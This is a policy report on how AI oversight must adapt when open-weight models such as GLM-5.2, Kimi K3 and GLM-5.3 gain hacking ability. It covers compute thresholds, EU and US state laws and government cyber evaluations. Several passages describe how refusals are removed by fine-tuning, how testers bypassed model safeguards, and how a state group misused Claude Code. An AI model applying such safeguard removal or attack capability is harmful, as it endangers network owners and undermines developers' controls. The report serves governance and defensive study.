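# Adapting AI oversight when dangerous capability spreads beyond a few developers

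## How AI oversight works now and which developers it covers

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence consists of the laws, voluntary agreements and company practices that governments and developers use to find out what an AI model can do and to try to prevent serious harm from it. Most of it is only a few years old, and most of it focuses on a small number of companies, known as frontier developers, because training a model at or near the highest ability of the day requires so much expensive hardware. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this training typically happens inside a few firms, which have become the main site of safety work.

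A regulator can monitor most of the serious risks by watching a few firms, as long as nobody else has models with the same dangerous abilities. Others could get such models if a developer publishes one for anyone to download, or if training one becomes cheap enough for small groups to afford. Current law only partly addresses these two possibilities.

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the long calculation that sets these numbers. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and offers access through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model.

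Keeping the model file private gives a developer a lot of control. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, where software can read, block or record requests and answers. If the records show a customer repeatedly looking for security holes in power-station software, the developer can close the account. If a fault turns up after release, such as a phrasing that reliably gets around the model's refusals, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model for everyone. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. Goemans and colleagues cite the case as a sign of what outsiders can build on top of a model. It also illustrates the developer's control, because Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts.

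Most of these controls don't work on a downloaded copy. The copy runs on the user's machine, so the developer gets no record of how it is used. The developer also has no account to close, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copies. Refusals are a partial exception because training builds them into the weights, so the copy keeps them. But a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training on chosen examples.

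How much oversight survives depends on where the copy of the model runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) graded twenty controls that act when someone uses a model, and fifteen were already supported by commercial technology. The grades rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and they hold only where the company serving the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into the model, but controls outside it can persist. For example, a cloud company that rents out servers for running an open-weight model can still check who its customers are. Ansari rated no control adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone with a large enough computer can also run the model without going through an outside company.

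Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that oversight working through the model needs closed models to stay ahead of open-weight ones, which are harder to make safe after release. Such oversight therefore depends on the capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching a given ability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 made the size of that gap a practical question for hacking ability.

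### Why the laws count operations

Most current laws apply to developers based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip running at full speed would take more than 3,000 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

Lawmakers had good reasons to use training compute as the measure. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training a model, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until afterward. Large computing clusters are also physical, draw a great deal of power and use chips from very few suppliers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) used the name "Big Compute" for the view that dangerous models are expensive, conspicuous and few. A regulator who holds this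 view can oversee the few developers of such models and leave everyone else alone. Kembery contrasted it with a "Proliferation" picture, in which models are smaller, easier to alter, often open-weight and easier to train unnoticed, and argued that rules designed for Big Compute would work badly under Proliferation.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. A US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting to the federal government at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses that number.

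Nobody outside the companies checks these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming how much compute a developer had used or whether it had disclosed all its training runs. The United Kingdom has no legal threshold, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works through voluntary agreements.

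### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places some duties on every provider of a "general-purpose" AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk. They must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

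The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Unless it does, the model's developer is the only judge of whether it is safe to release, as Kembery observed.

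The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties. Under Article 53(2), a provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, does not have to keep the technical documentation or supply the information for downstream companies. A foreign provider of such a model does not have to appoint a representative in the EU either. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. None of the exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk, so the provider of an open-weight model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations has the same duties on paper as the provider of a closed model of that size, while the provider of an open-weight model trained with 8 x 10^24 operations has almost none.

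A person who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification is very large. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 3 x 10^24 operations, which is a major project in itself. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

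Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, though several bills have been proposed. Three states have enacted laws that share most of their wording. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first, signed in September 2025; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026.

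All three build on the same definitions. A "foundation model" is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

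The statutes cover "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack clause would not seem to cover a hacker who directs an AI model at each step.

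The definition excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a library book or a website. Another foundation model does not count as such a source, so a large developer cannot drop a danger from its risk assessment on the grounds that a downloadable model already gives the same answer.

Large frontier developers carry most of the duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, respond if it does, use outside assessors, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that internal use, by default every three months. A frontier developer of any size must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases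 a new frontier model, publish a short transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Ordinary deadline for incident reports | Highest main penalty | Start |
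|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | None | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
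| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Over $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amendment that brought the law closer to California's also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with one based on revenue, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check and does not shrink when training methods improve, but it has no connection with what a model can do.

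Illinois went further than the other two on verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require yearly independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give that auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, and publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the law, and the auditor does not have to test the models independently. Companies below the thresholds are exempt from the audit requirement.

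### Who falls outside

The three state laws place no duties on a developer that never trains a model above 10^26 operations, however capable its models are and however much money it makes. A developer that crosses that line but takes in less than $500 million a year must produce the transparency report and the incident reports, but has few other duties. The main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignored its reporting duties would face no fine under them. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

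California's legislators acknowledged a gap in SB 53's coverage, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The law's only mechanism for recognizing when that time has come is a yearly review of its definitions.

The laws do not exempt foreign companies that publish model weights, but they are harder to enforce against them. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and all three states define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing its weights. A Chinese company above both thresholds would therefore owe New York a framework and a transparency report once people in the state could download its model.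 The company might not comply. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but that would have little effect on a company with no office or assets in the country, and winning the case would not remove the copies already downloaded.

People who modify a released model also seem to fall outside these laws, though the wording is slightly ambiguous. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads a model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations and uses 10^21 more to remove its refusals has used only that 10^21. A lawyer could argue that the modified model is itself a frontier model because the statutes include the original training run in a model's compute. Even then, the framework duties and main penalties would apply only if the modifier had $500 million in revenue.

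A company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model is not a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained a model. Laws in New York and Illinois do fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without registering $1,000 a day. But neither law defines that term, and only large frontier developers have to register, so the wording seems more likely to be a drafting mistake than an attempt to cover hosts.

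The incident rules also work poorly for open-weight models. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, but nobody needs authorization to download weights that the developer has made public. Reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. A company that serves a closed model can find misuse in its own records, while a company that published the weights will learn of it from outside sources such as news reports, if at all.

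### How a compute threshold loses its grip

Even if a compute threshold covers every dangerous model on the day a law passes, it will cover fewer of them each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs C operations today will need C / 6^t after t years.

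The three state laws begin to apply at 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a result that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 x 10^25 after one year, 2.8 x 10^24 after two and 4.6 x 10^23 after three. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 1.29 years (the solution to 6^t = 10), or a little over 15 months. After three years, a developer who wanted only to match today's model could do so without coming near any threshold in force.

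The calculation assumes that the rate holds, which is uncertain. In 2024 Kembery quoted an earlier estimate that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. Those rates give slower schedules.

| Assumed rate of improvement | Operations needed after one year for a result that takes 10^26 today | Time until the result needs less than 10^25 |
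|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 x 10^25 | 15 months |
| Doubling every 5.3 months | 2.1 x 10^25 | 18 months |
| Doubling every 8.4 months | 3.7 x 10^25 | 28 months |
| Doubling every 13 months | 5.3 x 10^25 | 43 months |

Across the whole range, the result falls below the European threshold in one to four years. Caution is also warranted because an average over many benchmarks may not describe a particular dangerous skill, and a small group benefits from a better method only once it learns of it, which may take a while if the inventor keeps it secret. But the calculation also leaves out the routes that need the least compute. A developer can use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a group that downloads published weights needs no training compute.

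Thresholds also miss whatever a model gains after training. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach high capability while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute when the model runs. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Goemans and colleagues give a real example: a technique for combining many attempts let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, perform on a par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. The extra computing at run time costs money, so this favours patient attackers with a few targets over those who want to run thousands of copies.

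In December 2026 it emerged that the state thresholds were already missing some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, made the same point on X and added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, backslashN wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest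 models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, New York or Illinois. If Anthropic has trained one model above that threshold, it is still a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But its framework and transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models, and California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving other models. Anything Anthropic publishes about its smaller models is voluntary. A rival that matched those models using the same amount of compute, and never trained anything larger, would have no obligations under the three states' laws, whatever its revenue. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these smaller models, though Kaplan's statement does not establish how many.

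Legislators can raise or lower a threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions, though any change needs a vote of the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The statute directs the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the biggest training runs keep growing, that means raising the threshold. Ansari's hardware paper cites a similar proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. A higher threshold would exempt companies that have fallen behind the leaders, but it would also exempt models whose abilities worried legislators a few years earlier.

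Lowering the compute threshold would bring many more developers under the law. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^26 floating-point operations, the threshold would have to fall sixfold every year, at the rate in Ho and colleagues' estimate. In just under four years it would reach 10^23, the level at which the European Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. The law would then cover many firms and laboratories with no special resources, and the regulator would no longer have the advantage of watching only a few companies.

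### Two kinds of target

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by AI policy researcher Helen Toner, explains this dilemma by distinguishing frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns whatever is most advanced at the time. For instance, a government that wants to know how fast the leading companies are moving should look at the largest training runs. A policy with a fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level falls over time.

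Most of the catastrophic risks in the state laws depend on a model reaching a fixed level of capability. A model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, even if better models exist by then. Yet the laws identify these models with a test suited to finding frontier models, which works only while no other models have the dangerous ability.

Nonproliferation means trying to stop a weapon or an ability from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation has relied on bomb materials being scarce and hard to make. Toner considers what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first have watched the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner expects that attempts to stop a given level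 of AI capability from spreading will similarly become more intrusive and less effective each year, and accepts them only as a way to delay the spread.

The delay gives defenders time. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous ability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During this period, people can study the ability in a closed model and prepare for its spread. Developers can run trials to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Utilities can repair their software. Governments can put checks on a chokepoint, which is a scarce input or service that an attacker needs, such as companies that make DNA to order. Toner does not promise that the time will be enough, and thinks that very fast progress or several new threats at once could overwhelm the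 effort. The buffer also lasts only as long as the capability gap, which a developer can close within hours by publishing a capable enough open-weight model.

Counterproliferation means finding, disrupting and defending against weapons that are spreading or have already spread. Its practitioners look for buyers, brokers and workshops, and assume they will miss some. AI oversight has little of this so far. Its laws require known companies to write reports, but they don't make anyone responsible for finding an unknown group that is running an altered copy of a published model.

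Intelligence services, nuclear inspectors and export-control offices had to make that change in the 1990s and 2000s, when nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons and strong encryption spread beyond the governments and large suppliers they were used to watching. Some adapted well and some did not. For each institution, we can ask what governments built it to detect, what it missed, what it changed and how well the change worked.

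## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: hacking ability reaches downloadable models

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to study the most advanced AI models. By late 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 of them, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It concentrated on frontier models, which were mostly closed, and tested open-weight models where they helped show how far abilities had spread. Testing open-weight models became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when two Chinese companies released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, open-weight models that could carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack without human help.

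### The UK study of the capability gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models. The institute measured the gap by release dates and tested two Chinese open-weight models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

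Some of the tests were narrow tasks that each required one kind of skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. UK AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 so that it could compare the results with older ones. Eighteen of the 70 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same pairs matched when the institute used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per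 task.

The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and the attack on it has 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months its senior in release date. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then.

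These results gave a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has few ranges, and because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan.

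The open-weight models also cost less to use. The institute's figures, shown in the table, are based on the developers' advertised prices. For the narrow tasks, the institute counted only those that both models in a pair solved every time.

| What the money bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run of "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
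| One narrow task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One narrow task, Opus 4.5 against V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

V4-Pro's range run cost less partly because it didn't get as far. On the narrow tasks, though, it did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the real costs may differ from the advertised ones.

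### Kimi K3 on the same network

Moonshot AI, also based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the version that Moonshot was already hosting, although AISI had intended to wait for the weights. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

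One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. US frontier models averaged 76.2%, according to Forkast (2026). UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

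Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed explains that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done this, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

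The model could take over the entire company network in "The Last Ones" despite having no successes at code execution in Chrome. Chrome is among the most heavily defended programs in use, while the network's designers made it vulnerable on purpose. Many real organizations also have poor security, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack a small, poorly protected company network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold there.

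Moonshot published the weights under its own licence. TechInformed reports that some companies selling access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, while companies that use it only internally do not. A criminal would ignore the licence, but hardware is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights need 2.8 terabytes of memory, which takes about twenty of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. A small group would probably have to rent those chips from a cloud company, where customer checks can still apply. This obstacle shrinks with time. In work that appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the general performance of frontier models within a year.

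### What the scores leave out

In "The Last Ones", nobody watches the network, no software interrupts an attack, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also give the model its initial access and made sure that a route to the end exists. A real attacker has to break in first and may find no such route.

Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate. If the runs are independent, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The rate per attempt matters less to an attacker who can keep trying, since at a true rate of 10%, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. On a defended network, failed attempts might reveal the attacker, but the test range cannot measure that.

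CAISI also combines results from different benchmarks into a single score for hacking ability, using a formula given in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves half of the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points higher would solve ten out of eleven. Most models' scores draw on several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error and covers only the skills that browser flaws test. Small differences on ExploitBench also deserve caution, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% only two weeks before the joint assessment gave it 24%.

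The institutes turned off the filters around the closed US models to test their full capability, but the public can only use those models with the filters on. The practical advantage of a closed model over a downloadable one for a criminal is therefore smaller than the difference between step 28.5 and step 17 suggests.

The open-weight models may also be more capable than the tests showed. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability and thinks its results slightly understate it. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

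The refusals did little to slow the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording did not signal bad intent. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more readily than US models did. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI easily got around this. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's model safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

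### GLM-5.3 and later estimates

In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap between open-weight and closed models might not hold. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. But in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and it did not know whether open-weight developers could repeat them. At the estimated gap, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

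Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, compares it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and concludes that both are strong at building complete attacks without human help. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in such a finding, but others also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's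 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

In October, Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

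Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary by ability and model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, which places GLM-5.3 further behind than the Anthropic comparison would suggest. If the 6-7 months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the closed models it matches date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. For general ability, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares models' release dates using a common index of benchmark scores.

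| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | General | Chinese models as a group | 4 months |
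| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

These figures show no clear trend. The two hacking estimates, from July and October, use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened. The gap in general ability has not closed steadily either. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind. Epoch AI estimated a gap of three months in October 2025 and found an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

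All of these figures start from the public release of a closed model. As Raschka points out, companies may have had the same ability earlier in unreleased models. The full delay between an ability first existing and becoming downloadable may therefore be longer. Defenders benefit from any extra months only if the company tells them what its unreleased model can do.

### Testing without the power to delay

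GLM-5.2's weights came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later, and published it on 17 July. Some delay was unavoidable because CAISI tested the model by downloading the published weights and running them on its own servers. This method accurately shows what an attacker with a private copy would have, but testing can't begin until attackers can download the weights too. Similarly, Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its findings on 12 December. That delay did little harm because the model was weaker at hacking than US models that were already available.

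The findings on Kimi K3 appeared four days before the planned release of the weights, which was possible because Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could have warned Moonshot and the public in time, but they could not have ordered a delay. UK AISI is a research organization that describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and both institutes rely on voluntary agreements for early access. The joint assessment makes no recommendation on whether Moonshot should publish the weights.

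*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Government bodies in both countries have recognized that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest protections available, but there is no clear procedure for restricting a release after a worrying test result. Zhang adds that officials would need more confidence in the tests than current methods allow, and quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. An agency with the power to delay Kimi K3 would have had to decide within days whether one completed run out of ten justified a delay.

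The state laws would not have filled this gap. Their heaviest duties in California, New York and Illinois begin at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. If the doubling continues, Z.ai will pass the threshold in 2028 and first owe those states a safety framework in 2029. Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after Z.ai announced the model.

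The institutes' results are still useful as a warning. UK AISI wrote its July study largely for people who defend computer systems and described the gap as a short period in which to prepare. Tests on the closed model are the most valuable for this purpose because they show defenders, months in advance, what to expect from open-weight models. Tests on the open-weight model then establish whether the ability has arrived. After that, an agency can do little more than track the model's spread. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period, but download counts don't show who has the copies or what they do with them.

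### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can test both the model and the altered version that a malicious user might make. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. They then compared the result with other companies' open-weight models and with leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3.

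Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available in open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The findings are out of date because open-weight models are now far more capable than gpt-oss. The method, malicious fine-tuning, is still relevant because it addresses a weakness in the government tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Malicious fine-tuning comes closer to an upper bound, but a later group might exceed it with better data, better training methods, or tools that did not exist when the developer ran its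 tests.

OpenAI's two comparisons also set different standards. Comparing gpt-oss with the "High" level tests it against a fixed capability, so the result doesn't depend on what other companies release. Comparing it with existing open-weight models measures only what the new release adds. If every developer relied on that second standard, each could add a little to what was freely available and raise the baseline for the next. After enough releases, the public would have a dangerous ability that no developer had judged itself responsible for releasing.

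If a developer skips such a test, outsiders have very little to check. CAISI looked for Z.ai's own figures on GLM-5.2 and found results for coding but none for hacking ability or model safeguards.

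## Nuclear inspectors after Iraq: from checking declarations to looking for hidden sites

AI regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, relied in the same way on what governments told it. That year, after the Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had spent most of a decade on a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting twice a year. The IAEA then had to work out how to look for nuclear activities that governments had not declared.

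### Checking the accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each government begins by sending the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the places that hold it.

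Inspectors check the list much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant, they calculate:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

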